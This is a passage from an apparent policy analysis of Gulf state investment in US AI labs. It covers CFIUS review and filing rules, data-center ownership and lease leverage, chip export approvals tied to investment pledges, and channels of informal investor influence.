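- a part in substantive decisions about critical technology, sensitive personal data or critical infrastructure, "other than through voting of shares"

Because of the last few words, ordinary votes never trigger a review by themselves. The definition of technical information also excludes information about a company's financial performance, so a lab could send MGX its quarterly accounts without triggering a review. A veto over the release of a new model probably would trigger one if the model counted as critical technology.

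### When the parties must file

Notifying CFIUS is usually voluntary, but two rules make it mandatory, one of which is aimed at state investors. eCFR's *Substantial interest* requires the parties to file if the investor acquires at least 25% of the votes in a TID business and a single foreign state holds at least 49% of the votes in the investor. National and regional governments count together, so Abu Dhabi's interest in MGX counts as the UAE's. Abu Dhabi almost certainly holds more than 49% of MGX, whereas the Saudi state holds only 16.9% of Kingdom Holding.

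This rule's 25% threshold excludes every Gulf stake in a lab. At Anthropic, the Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the general vote, so MGX would need just over half of them to reach 25%. At the first day's closing price, those shares would cost about $470 billion, more than nine times MGX's first fund.

The other rule has no minimum stake. eCFR's *Mandatory declarations* requires a filing at least 30 days before completion if the deal gives the investor control or one of the listed rights and the lab would need a license to export its critical technology to the investor's country. Some license exceptions remove the duty to file, but most don't. The penalty for failing to file can be up to $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater.

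In 2020, this export test replaced an older one based on industry codes, according to a rule published by GovInfo. Two of the official examples printed with the regulation still apply the old test. In one of them, a 4% investor with a board observer does not have to file, though that investor might have to under the current rule.

### Three cases

Suppose that an Abu Dhabi state fund wants to own 2% of an American lab, and that the lab is a TID business.

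| | 2% of the votes, no other rights | 2% of the votes and a board observer | Money in a US-managed fund that buys 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the Abu Dhabi fund gain control? | No | No | No |
| Does it gain a right that allows a review? | No | Yes | No, if it stays out of the manager's decisions and receives no technical information |
| Can CFIUS review the purchase? | No | Yes | No |
| Must the parties file? | No | Only if exporting the lab's critical technology to the UAE requires a license | No |

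The first case is close to an official example in CustomsMobile's *Transactions that are not covered investments*, in which a foreign company buys 7% of the votes in a TID business on the open market, purely as a passive investment. That purchase is not a covered investment. The same would be true of shares bought in a private funding round, as long as no side agreement added one of the listed rights. MGX's known purchases of Anthropic shares look like this case, although its private agreements could contain a term that changes the result.

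Only the observer changes the result in the second case. Once CFIUS has cleared the arrangement, the investor can buy more shares fairly freely. In another official example, an investor with a 4% stake and an observer buys another 5%, and the new purchase isn't a covered investment because it brings no additional rights. CFIUS would have to review the investment again if the larger stake gave the investor control.

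In the third case, the fund's manager is called the general partner, and the investors who supply most of the money are limited partners. eCFR's *Specific clarification for investment funds* lets a foreign limited partner sit on the fund's advisory board without triggering a review if an American general partner exclusively manages the fund. The foreign partner must not be able to approve investments or to dismiss the general partner on its own, and it must not receive the lab's technical information. The regulation doesn't limit how much of the fund's money the foreign partner can supply.

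An Abu Dhabi fund could therefore provide most of the capital behind a 2% stake and collect most of the profit, while an American manager held the voting rights. If the manager gave the fund nonpublic technical information from the lab, the fund's indirect investment would become reviewable, and a filing could be mandatory.

MGX's own fund reverses this arrangement, with a Gulf state company managing money that comes partly from outsiders. The outsiders' money doesn't make the fund less foreign. If MGX controls the general partner, the fund can't use the exemption for American managers. The 49% test depends only on who owns the general partner, so Abu Dhabi could meet it even if outsiders supplied most of the capital.

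### Why both sides prefer "purely financial" terms

A CFIUS review may take longer than a funding round allows, so a lab that can fill its round with other investors has little reason to wait for one. CFIUS has 30 days to assess a declaration, which is a short filing. A full notice can take 105 days, not counting preparation: 45 for review, 45 for investigation and 15 for a presidential decision. The federal government's shutdown in the fall of 2025 paused the deadlines in all cases for six weeks.

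An investor can avoid all this by giving up the sensitive rights. Before the current rules took effect, Winston & Strawn's *Who Will Be an Excepted Investor Under the Proposed CFIUS Regulations* described companies and fund managers limiting foreign investors' rights "rather than submit a CFIUS filing." The investor also avoids questions about its owners and its ties to China. It gives up fairly little, since most of these rights would end anyway if the company went public.

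In 2024, for example, G42 and Cerebras, an American AI chip company, notified CFIUS of G42's plan to buy Cerebras shares. They then changed the terms so that G42 would receive only non-voting shares, and Cerebras argued that the purchase no longer fell under CFIUS's authority. In March 2025, Cerebras announced that CFIUS had cleared the investment.

Calling an investment "purely financial" is therefore a legal strategy as well as a description of what the investor wants. It also usefully gives a lab a convenient reason to refuse a Gulf fund that asks for a board observer. But the terms cover only the investor's written rights, and two funds with identical contracts could have very different relationships with a lab's executives.

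Skipping a filing is riskier when the investor receives one of the listed rights. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*, if the parties don't file, the government can review the deal at any later time. Clearance gives them a "safe harbor" from a second review unless they misled CFIUS or broke their agreement with it.

### Conditions, forced sales and prohibitions

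If CFIUS finds a risk that other laws don't adequately address, it usually tries to negotiate conditions with the parties. Its annual report for 2025 lists typical conditions, such as limiting who can see certain technology, keeping facilities in the United States, restricting communications between the company and its investor, and requiring government approval before the investor increases its stake. Officials were monitoring 234 sets of conditions at the end of 2025 and made 40 site visits that year.

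CFIUS itself can't permanently prohibit a deal, but it can refer the case to the president, who can block a purchase or order the investor to sell shares it already owns. To do either, the president must find credible evidence that the foreign investor might take action that threatens to impair national security, and must also find that no other law provides adequate authority to deal with the threat (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

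The president rarely prohibits a transaction. Of the 207 notices filed in 2025, CFIUS cleared 15 after the parties signed agreements to reduce the risk, and the president prohibited two transactions. In seven other cases, the parties abandoned the deal after CFIUS found no acceptable conditions or proposed ones they wouldn't accept. The prospect of a prohibition can therefore end a deal without any public order.

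In 2023 Bloomberg reported that US officials had made Prosperity7, a venture fund belonging to the state oil company Saudi Aramco, sell its shares in Rain AI, a chip startup that Sam Altman had backed. The case shows that a minority stake in an AI company can concern CFIUS when CFIUS has the authority to act.

### The faster route for known investors

On February 21, 2025, the White House issued the America First Investment Policy, in which it promised allies and partners a "fast track" through CFIUS. Investors would have to show "verifiable distance and independence" from foreign adversaries, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Public Comments Closing Soon on Known Investor Program* (2026). The White House also welcomed passive investment from every country, including non-controlling stakes with no governance rights or access to nonpublic technology, the kind Gulf funds were already taking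 in the labs.

The Treasury tested the faster route in 2025 with a group of investors that file often. They answered a questionnaire about themselves in advance so that CFIUS wouldn't have to collect all their information again for each deal. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) notes that joining doesn't guarantee a particular outcome or remove any duty to file. The Treasury asked for public comments in February 2026, and an American official expects the program to begin in 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*).

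Emirati investors have the filing record that the program requires. They took part in 61 notices and 15 declarations from 2023 to 2025. Saudi investors took part in 10 notices and 6 declarations, and Qatari investors in 5 notices and 2 declarations. These figures include deals that the parties withdrew and filed again. Steptoe's *Insights From the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* reports that the UAE was also among the top three countries, with Japan and Canada, when CFIUS counted each 2025 transaction once.

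Distance from China may be harder to prove. The proposed criteria call for limited ties to adversary countries in ownership, governance, personnel and supply chains, according to Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program* (2026). G42, one of MGX's founding partners, removed its Chinese technology only after American pressure. The law firm Pillsbury expects the program to mainly benefit frequent filers from countries CFIUS considers low-risk, and it is unclear whether the UAE is one of them. The Treasury kept the pilot confidential, so outsiders don't know whether MGX or Mubadala took part.

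The program wouldn't speed up passive purchases, which need no review. Its main effect on the labs could be to make other deals easier. If a known investor could get an observer seat approved in a few weeks, a lab could no longer cite a slow review, its best excuse for refusing one.

### Reviews and inquiries involving the labs

No CFIUS review of a Gulf stake in OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI or SpaceX is publicly known, nor is any condition placed on such a stake. This is only weak evidence that no review took place, because CFIUS must by law keep filings confidential and won't confirm or deny that it has received one. Its annual report counts cases by country but doesn't name the companies.

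The filings CFIUS counted could include one about a lab. In 2025 it handled eight filings by Emirati investors that involved critical technology companies. Only one filing of any kind that year involved Qatari investors, and it also concerned a critical technology company. The Qatar Investment Authority first invested in Anthropic that September, so the Qatari filing could have been about Anthropic, but it could equally have been about a company with no connection to AI models.

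The nearest known case in Congress concerns Twitter. In October 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company, Senator Chris Murphy asked CFIUS to review Saudi investors' holdings in it. CFIUS never announced a result. xAI acquired Twitter, by then renamed X, in 2025, so any holdings the investors kept would since have become SpaceX shares. Congressional committees don't publish all their letters, so they may also have asked the labs about Gulf investors privately.

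### Companies with classified contracts

Separate rules require companies that handle classified information to hold a facility clearance. A company can't obtain or keep one if a foreign investor has power over its management that could expose secrets or disrupt classified work, unless that risk is mitigated. Officials call such power foreign ownership, control or influence. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency oversees most of these companies.

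These rules apply for as long as the company holds a clearance, whereas CFIUS examines one transaction at a time. They also cover more kinds of relationship. The standard disclosure form asks about foreign holders of 5% or more of any class of shares, foreign directors, foreign debts, contracts with foreign parties and income from foreign customers. MGX's estimated holding in Anthropic is below 5%. A lab could have to report a large contract with a Gulf state company even if that company owned none of the lab's shares.

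The government's response depends on how much power the investor has. If a foreign minority investor has no right to a board seat, a board resolution that excludes it from classified matters may be enough. A security control agreement covers an investor that has a board seat but not control, and a special security agreement covers one that effectively controls the company. The strictest arrangements are proxy agreements and voting trusts, under which the foreign owner transfers its voting rights to American citizens whom the government has approved.

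The clearance rules matter most for SpaceX, which launches classified satellites, although a stake as small as Humain's, estimated at 0.25%, would hardly matter under them. All three labs received Defense Department contracts worth up to $200 million each in 2025, but not all such work is classified. For a lab that wants more classified work, the rules are another reason to keep Gulf investors off the board.

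### Whether the screening is adequate

Defenders of the system can argue that it focuses on the investments that pose a danger. A passive 2% shareholder can't see a lab's code or choose its directors, and foreigners buy listed American shares every day. If CFIUS had to review every such purchase, it would have less time for serious cases. It already has many deals to sort through. In 2025 it identified thousands of unreported deals that it might have been able to review. It opened formal inquiries into 62 of them and requested a filing for nine.

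The weakness is that CFIUS must establish its authority over a purchase before it can weigh the risk. Its annual report lists foreign government control of an investor, and several investments by one investor in the same sector, as possible causes for concern. Both apply to MGX. But if all of MGX's purchases were passive, CFIUS never had the authority to consider them together. *Strengthening Transparency, Eligibility, and Jurisdictional Scope in Foreign Investment Reviews* (Swift and Soh, 2026), a comment to the Treasury, calls for changes to both the scope of reviews and the rules for known investors. Swift and Soh work at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank.

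If MGX had an observer at a lab, CFIUS could restrict its communications with the company and require approval for larger stakes. Oddly, MGX faces no such restrictions as a passive investor, and its executives can meet the lab's managers whenever both sides like.

Critics can also point to a possible conflict of interest, because only the president can prohibit a deal, and a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy into the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. There is no evidence that this affected a CFIUS case, but any effect would be very hard to detect because the reviews are confidential.

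Human rights are largely outside the scope of CFIUS review. The law lists factors such as defense production, nonproliferation and cooperation against terrorism, but not how an investor's government treats its own citizens. A final clause lets the president or the committee consider other factors, so officials could take surveillance of dissidents into account if they could connect it to American security. They couldn't block a deal merely because it enriches an autocrat. Biddle's objection to Anthropic's Emirati shareholder would remain even if CFIUS had examined and cleared every purchase.

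CFIUS is just as poorly suited to judging the influence that comes from a lab's hope of future investment. If a lab softens its position to please a likely investor, that investor has gained no contractual right for a regulator to find, and may not own shares yet. CFIUS also doesn't review an agreement to rent a data center in Abu Dhabi, because nobody is buying part of an American business. The government's main control over that kind of agreement is the export license for the chips.

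## Examining the data-center deals that accompany the shares

A lab that rents computing capacity depends far more on the data center's owner than on a small shareholder. OpenAI would still have the same chips if MGX sold all its OpenAI shares, but it would lose everything running in a data center if the owner cut off the electricity. Partly for this reason, Amodei's memo opposed large Gulf data centers but accepted Gulf shareholders.

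Whether a data-center deal gives a Gulf investor that kind of power depends on who owns the site, who runs it, who gets the capacity, and which country's police can enter.

### What the owner of a site controls

Several companies usually share an AI data center. One owns the land and the building, another may own the chips, and an operator runs the machines for the lab that uses them. At a Stargate site under construction in New Mexico, for example, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*.

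A data center's owner has influence over a lab even before the site opens, because the lab plans its next models around the date when new capacity arrives. A contract can make the owner pay for delays, but that doesn't replace the missing chips. Electricity matters just as much. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that a Saudi state fund agreed in November 2026 to lend Humain up to $667 million. The loans cover chips for about 25 megawatts but grid connections for up to 1 gigawatt, 40 times as much. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) interprets this as a bet that "whoever controls the connection gets to set the terms for everyone downstream."

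A data center's owner often has the most leverage over a lab when the lease expires. Suppose a lab pays $1 billion a year for a site, earns $2 billion a year from it, and would need a year to replace it. Leaving would cost the lab $2 billion in income and save $1 billion in rent, a net loss of $1 billion. The lab is therefore better off agreeing to any demand that costs it less than $1 billion, whether the owner wants extra rent for that year or a favor. A 2% shareholder has no comparable leverage when it threatens to sell, because someone else will buy the shares.

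The owner would also lose $500 million in rent if the talks failed and it needed six months to find another tenant. Bargaining power therefore depends on which side can replace the other sooner, and a shortage of computing capacity favors the owner.

These numbers depend on a court enforcing the lease until it ends. That is a safe assumption with a Texas landlord, who can't change Texas law, but less safe when the landlord belongs to a government that writes the laws, runs the electricity company and issues the visas.

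### Gulf money in American sites

MGX was one of four initial equity funders of Stargate, with SoftBank, OpenAI and Oracle. The Information reported in January 2025 that SoftBank and OpenAI would each own 40%, leaving at most 20% for Oracle and MGX together. MGX's exact share isn't public. SoftBank took charge of the financing and OpenAI of operations, so MGX's role was to supply money. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, omits MGX when it describes Stargate as a joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank.

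The buildings that carry the Stargate name also don't all belong to one company. At the first site, in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe constructed the buildings with money from investment firms. Oracle rents them and installs the chips, and OpenAI rents the computing capacity from Oracle. So MGX can back the program with equity without being OpenAI's landlord in Abilene.

If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe rent in Abilene and would have to find another user for the chips. Any project MGX had helped fund would repay its lenders first, so MGX would be among the first to lose money. MGX has leverage earlier, when a project needs more equity, because it can refuse to provide it. Refusing could delay a data center but wouldn't give MGX the power to shut one down.

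The Aligned Data Centers deal is different because it made MGX a part owner of the landlord. Investors completed their purchase of all of Aligned for about $40 billion in July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *AIP, MGX and BlackRock's GIP complete Aligned Data Centers acquisition*. The buyers were MGX, BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners and the Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Partnership, an investment group that MGX helped found. *Aligned Data Centers sold for $40bn in record deal* (Dina, 2026) calls it the largest data-center deal ever. MGX may hold its stake partly through the partnership, and the size of that stake isn't public.

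The Real Deal's *BlackRock, MGX investing $5B into Aligned Data Centers to supercharge growth* (2026) reports that Aligned owns and operates its sites, which include campuses in Dallas, Atlanta, Chile, Brazil and Mexico. The capacity goes to whichever companies lease it, not to MGX or to labs in which MGX holds shares. The new owners committed $5 billion for expansion, so they have some say in where Aligned builds next.

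A lab that rented from Aligned would have some protection against pressure from MGX, because BlackRock and the other owners want the rent and American courts would hear any dispute. Aligned could still end the lease and find another tenant if the lab defaulted. Aligned's lenders could take over the buildings if it defaulted on its debts, but large tenants normally negotiate a promise that a new owner will honor their leases. Physical access is a separate risk, because even if the tenant locks its own server rooms, the landlord's staff maintain the power and cooling around them. CFIUS could impose conditions on that access if it had authority over the purchase.

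### Stargate UAE and the Abu Dhabi campus

In Abu Dhabi, the landlord has much closer ties to the government. Sheikh Tahnoon and Donald Trump's administration announced a 5-gigawatt campus there in May 2025. G42 builds it and American companies help operate it, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first phase is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster that OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate.

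The two governments reserved the campus's capacity for large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers. They also promised to strengthen the checks on who uses it. This limits G42's bargaining power, because it can't evict OpenAI and rent the chips to a Chinese company. But an American cloud company could take over the space, and probably would, because computing capacity is scarce.

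Control over operations gives OpenAI and Oracle real protection, because their staff can decide what runs on the machines, encrypt the data and shut the system down. But G42's subsidiary Khazna Data Centers builds and maintains the site, and the Emirati state controls the electricity. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). In a shortage, the government would have to choose between the campus and other electricity customers.

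The terms covering default in the Stargate UAE contracts aren't public. The contracts may send disputes to international arbitration or to the courts of Abu Dhabi's financial center, which apply English law. Either could award OpenAI compensation if G42 broke the lease, but neither could quickly restore OpenAI's engineers' physical access to the site.

The site also carries a risk of military attack, from which its hosts cannot fully protect a lab. After the war between the United States, Israel and Iran began in February 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans, and four of them expected a network of data centers across the country instead of a single campus. Officials were considering air defenses and underground buildings.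 G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

This redesign could change who uses the site. Two people told Reuters that officials were considering mountain facilities for the most sensitive data, including military data. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, had already said that Stargate UAE could connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced models. The Emirati state can therefore use the campus as a customer of the American cloud companies there.

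### Humain and xAI in Saudi Arabia

In November 2025, Humain and xAI announced that they would jointly develop a Saudi data center of at least 500 megawatts, with Nvidia supplying the chips. They haven't made public how they would divide the ownership and capacity, or what would happen if either defaulted. Humain also became a shareholder in xAI and then SpaceX, so depending on the contract, it could be its partner's landlord as well as a part owner.

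Humain has made more visible progress with other customers. It plans 84 megawatts of additional capacity with Nvidia, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The customer could be xAI, but nothing published confirms that. The cloud company Nebius is the first customer of a separate campus on the Red Sea, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). Nearby, Humain and the developer DataVolt have begun building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5 gigawatts, as MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports.

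The state's involvement in the site would affect how a default was handled. The National Infrastructure Fund is the lender for Humain's November loans, and Nexithon Technologies reports that the state oil company Aramco owns 49% of Humain. If Humain missed a payment, one part of the Saudi state would decide whether to take assets from another. A private bank might sell the chips to the highest bidder, while a state lender could keep funding a loss-making project for strategic reasons. Whether that reassured or worried a tenant would depend on its relations with the government.

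### The French campus

MGX is also helping to fund a €50 billion campus in Fouju, a village of 650 people outside Paris. Its partners are France's state investment bank Bpifrance, the chipmaker Nvidia and Mistral, a French AI company that competes with the American labs. *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*, an AFP report published by Terra Daily in June 2026, says that residents are worried and that a regional environmental authority considers the project's scale "extraordinary".

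Varghese reports that MGX, Bpifrance and Mistral plan up to 3 gigawatts of data-center capacity through their joint venture, Campus AI, and that Mistral gets priority access. Priority access normally lets a customer claim capacity before others do, but the customer still has to pay for it. If 1 gigawatt were ready and Mistral wanted 300 megawatts, Mistral could claim its share first, and the venture could rent the other 700 megawatts to Mistral's competitors.

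Of these arrangements, Mistral's joint venture with the Emirati investor MGX probably protects the AI company best. Mistral is a partner in the venture that will be its landlord, so it can object from inside if MGX wants to change the terms. A French state bank is also a partner, and French courts would handle a default unless the partners have agreed on arbitration. The terms for a partner that fails to pay its share aren't public. In many joint ventures, the other partners can then buy or dilute its stake. Under such terms, Mistral could lose some or all of its stake if it ran short of money and MGX didn't.

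Mistral has also funded computing capacity by selling multi-year units of it in advance to five companies and institutions, including the chip-equipment maker ASML and the shipping group CMA CGM (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*). The sale gave them no shares. A lab with enough committed customers can use the same method to reduce its need for Gulf capital, although it then owes those customers a working data center.

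### How much capacity exists

Most of these projects were still plans or construction sites at the end of 2026. In December G42 finished two buildings at the Abu Dhabi campus, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* and Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026). The buildings will provide the campus's first 200 megawatts, 4% of the planned total, but Telecompaper reports that the equipment was only entering testing.

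| Project | Planned capacity | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus | 5 gigawatts, including 1 gigawatt for Stargate UAE | First 200 megawatts built, in testing |
| Humain and xAI | At least 500 megawatts | No operating capacity publicly reported |
| Humain and DataVolt, Red Sea coast | 1.5 gigawatts | First 100 megawatts under construction |
| Campus AI, France | Up to 3 gigawatts | Planned |
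| Aligned, Americas | More than 6.4 gigawatts, including existing sites | Partly operating |

Aligned's total combines operating and planned capacity, so it is a poor guide to how much a tenant could use today. MGX has published a larger figure for all its portfolio companies, whose contracted capacity it expected to pass 8 gigawatts by the end of 2026, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX Doubles Down on AI* (2026). Contracted capacity can include buildings that don't exist yet, and MGX owns only part of some of these companies. The figure probably includes some of Aligned's sites, so adding the two totals would count those sites twice.

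### When a lab rents from a company with Gulf shareholders

Anthropic has no known data center in the Gulf, but it rents computing capacity from SpaceX, which Gulf investors partly own. It agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month ($15 billion a year) until May 2029 for capacity at two data-center clusters, Colossus and Colossus II. Either company can cancel on 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. At an October 2026 meeting, MGX's directors noted SpaceX's faster revenue growth from leasing computing capacity.

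The Gulf investors get little from Anthropic's contract with SpaceX. Humain owns an estimated 0.25% of SpaceX, which corresponds to about $38 million of Anthropic's yearly payments, before SpaceX's costs. Humain can't cancel the contract or raise the price, because Elon Musk controls SpaceX.

MGX has a financial interest in both Anthropic and SpaceX. If Anthropic paid SpaceX an extra $1 billion in rent, an investor with a 2% stake in Anthropic would bear about $20 million of the cost, ignoring taxes. MGX would need at least 2% of SpaceX to get that back. Since xAI's shareholders received only a fifth of the merged company, MGX would have needed about 10% of xAI to reach 2% of SpaceX that way. MGX would therefore probably lose money from a rent increase, so it is unlikely to support a SpaceX executive who wanted to charge Anthropic more.

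Musk's power to cancel is the larger danger for Anthropic, since he also owns a competing lab. Ninety days is a short time to replace that much capacity. By contrast, Anthropic has a 20-year lease on about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus owned by the data-center company TeraWulf. The long lease protects Anthropic from an owner who refuses to renew, but it also commits the company to paying for a site it may no longer want in the 2040s.

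Outsiders know the SpaceX terms only because SpaceX had to publish a prospectus. Even then, the SEC's staff asked whether SpaceX had considered filing the agreement itself. G42 and Humain are private and publish no such filings, so a similar cancellation clause in an Abu Dhabi or Riyadh deal could stay secret for years.

### Investment in exchange for chips

The United States controls exports of advanced AI chips, so a Gulf data center that uses them needs US permission as well as money. Washington linked that permission to investment in its agreements with the UAE. In March 2025 the UAE committed to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The White House attributed the commitment to a meeting between Trump and Sheikh Tahnoon, according to Fidelity's *UAE commits to $1.4 trillion US investment, White House says*.

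In the AI agreement in May, the UAE made a more specific promise to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers "at least as large and as powerful" as those in the UAE (White House, 2025). It also agreed to cut its AI ties with China, according to Reuters. In October, Bloomberg reported that Washington had approved the first chip exports under the deal after the UAE made concrete plans to match the investment dollar for dollar.

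The matching promise is loosely worded. Aligned's 6.4 gigawatts exceed the planned capacity of the Abu Dhabi campus, but some of that capacity is in Latin America, much of it existed or was already planned before MGX invested, and MGX shares the ownership. If MGX owned a third, its share would be about 2.1 gigawatts. "Invest in" could cover all 6.4 gigawatts, MGX's share, or only the new capacity that MGX's money pays for. Under the first reading, the UAE could keep the promise without adding any data centers in the United States.

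The Saudi bargain was less exact, and its published terms contain no promise to match data centers one for one. Saudi Arabia committed in May 2025 to invest $600 billion in the United States, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). When the crown prince visited Washington in November, the two countries signed further agreements that the White House presented as building on that commitment.

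On November 19, 2025, the United States authorized G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported that both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that the department would monitor them.

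These approvals were small compared with the 500,000 chips a year pledged to the UAE. G42's share would be a fifth of that, or 100,000 chips a year, so its approval for 35,000 covered about a third of one year's share. Each chip needs roughly 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, so 35,000 chips need about 70 megawatts, roughly a third of the campus's first 200 megawatts. The full 500,000 chips need about 1 gigawatt, and at that yearly rate the whole campus would take around five years to fill.

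Most of the planned chips would go to American companies operating in the UAE, not to the Emirati company G42. Microsoft, for instance, obtained separate licenses for its own data centers there. Ownership affects who gains access, because G42 can't legally decide what runs on Microsoft's chips even though they are in the UAE. It does choose the day-to-day use of its own chips, subject to the license conditions.

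### Whether the shares helped to obtain sites or chips

Gulf partnerships with the labs were mostly announced before the share purchases, which suggests that Gulf investors didn't use their shares to secure data centers and chip supplies. G42 announced a partnership with OpenAI in October 2023, a year before MGX bought any OpenAI shares. Humain announced its data center with xAI before its $3 billion share purchase, though the companies may have negotiated the two together.

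The chip approvals of November 2025 don't follow shareholdings either.

| Country | Known state investments in frontier labs at the time | Chip approval for a national AI company that month |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | Only the state's minority interest in Kingdom Holding | Yes |
| Qatar | Anthropic, xAI | No |

Saudi Arabia received chips with almost no investment in the labs, while Qatar owned shares in two of them and was not part of the announcement. Three countries are too few to prove much, and Qatar may not have asked for chips. But these cases make it unlikely that a country needed lab shares to receive chips, or that owning them was enough.

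MGX's record also suggests that owning shares in a lab doesn't guarantee a data-center deal with it. MGX has owned shares in Anthropic without getting a Gulf data center from the company. It was also already a shareholder in xAI when OpenAI won the first spot at the Abu Dhabi campus. The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk tried to block that deal unless xAI was included, so having MGX as a shareholder evidently hadn't secured xAI a spot there.

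Investment in American data centers, which the UAE had explicitly promised, did help secure the chip approval. The UAE's ambassador mentioned these investments when he welcomed the approval in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (Al Otaiba, 2025). The administration may have had other motives too, including the Emirati payments to the Trump family's business. MGX's purchases of lab shares probably supported the relationship more generally, by showing that the UAE was serious about American AI and giving its officials regular contact with the labs' leaders.

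The shares, sites and chips seem to come from the same relationship. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both the company that buys the shares and the company that builds the campus, and he negotiated with the president who controls the export licenses. That explanation fits the evidence better than the idea that one purchase led to the next. It also means a lab can't judge MGX's shareholding separately from the data-center deals, because a dispute over a data center would be with the same people.

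### Who comes to depend on whom

OpenAI and the American officials behind these deals argue that the deals tie the Gulf to American technology. The argument is stronger for data centers than for shares. A country whose data centers run on Nvidia chips needs American software, spare parts and, within several years, replacement chips. Washington can refuse the next shipment if the UAE breaks its promises on China. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, describes the approvals as part of a policy of "Compute Diplomacy" and expects them to set a precedent for other countries.

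This dependence weakens after delivery, however. Although the United States can withhold new chips, it can't easily retrieve those already running, which can remain useful for years. An American operator on the site would notice if someone moved them, which is one reason the operating arrangements matter as much as the license.

Critics worry more about the effect on the lab. Suppose OpenAI discovered that an Emirati ministry was using its models to track dissidents. OpenAI could close the account, as it could any other customer's, but the UAE's national security adviser also chairs OpenAI's landlord and one of its shareholders. Refusing the government would put a data center at risk as well as a sale, and OpenAI would have more to lose with every building it filled.

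For now, losing its computing capacity in the UAE would do OpenAI only modest harm. In late 2025 Sam Altman put the company's total commitments at about 30 gigawatts. The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would be less than 1% of that, and the whole of Stargate UAE about 3%. The harm would be greater if much of the 30 gigawatts is never built or if OpenAI comes to rely on the UAE to serve customers across the region. The campus is within 3,200 kilometers of nearly half the world's population, and few other sites could serve all of them as quickly.

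The Gulf governments are also vulnerable, because their projects need foreign tenants. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September 2026 that Humain was planning more than 6 gigawatts of capacity and seeking an initial $2.5 billion from local and international investors. A government that evicted an American lab over a political quarrel would frighten the other tenants and lenders it needs. This risk deters eviction most while most of the buildings are still empty.

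## Looking for influence that no contract records

A state investor can affect a lab's choices without a vote, a board seat or a lease. Executives may avoid offending a fund because they hope it will invest again, or they may adapt a product to please its government. Informal influence leaves few documents, so outsiders have to work out what it would look like and check whether the known facts fit.

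| Channel | How it could work | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Hope of future money | Executives avoid upsetting a fund they want in the next round | The lab gives way before a round closes and becomes firmer afterwards |
| Personal access | The investor puts its case directly to the people in charge | Decisions follow private meetings and skip the lab's usual review |
| Commercial accommodation | The lab adapts a product or starts a venture to please the investor's government | The lab refuses the same terms to similar countries that own no shares |
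| Influence in Washington | The investor wins over the officials who regulate the lab | Officials overrule their own experts in the investor's favor |

### The hope of future money

Amodei's memo conceded that likely future investors would have some soft power over Anthropic. How much they have depends on what the lab would lose if they walked away:

*most a lab should give up = investor's money × fraction nobody else would replace × net benefit of each dollar*

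Suppose each dollar of new money is worth 20 cents more to the lab than the shares it sells to get that dollar. Those 20 cents are the lab's net benefit.

| Situation | Investor's money | Share of the round | Fraction nobody else would replace | Most the lab should give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 ($30 billion round) | $0.5 billion | 1.7% | 10% | $10 million |
| OpenAI, March 2026 ($122 billion round) | $3 billion | 2.5% | 50% | $300 million |
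| The same OpenAI round, extreme case | $12 billion | 9.8% | 100% | $2.4 billion |
| Anthropic after its listing | $1 billion | No round under way | 1% | $2 million |

The fractions are assumptions. The $0.5 billion fits Bloomberg's report that MGX was discussing hundreds of millions of dollars. The $3 billion is a guess, equal to a quarter of what remained of OpenAI's round after Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank committed. In the extreme case, MGX supplies all of that remainder, and no other investor would provide it.

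MGX co-led both rounds, but its bargaining power could have been 30 times as great at OpenAI. Most of the difference comes from the amount of money and how easily each lab could replace it. Anthropic's February round closed at $30 billion, two days after Bloomberg reported that it was set to raise more than $20 billion. Anthropic could probably have turned MGX away and still raised more than $20 billion. OpenAI needed far more, and few investors can contribute several billion dollars at once.

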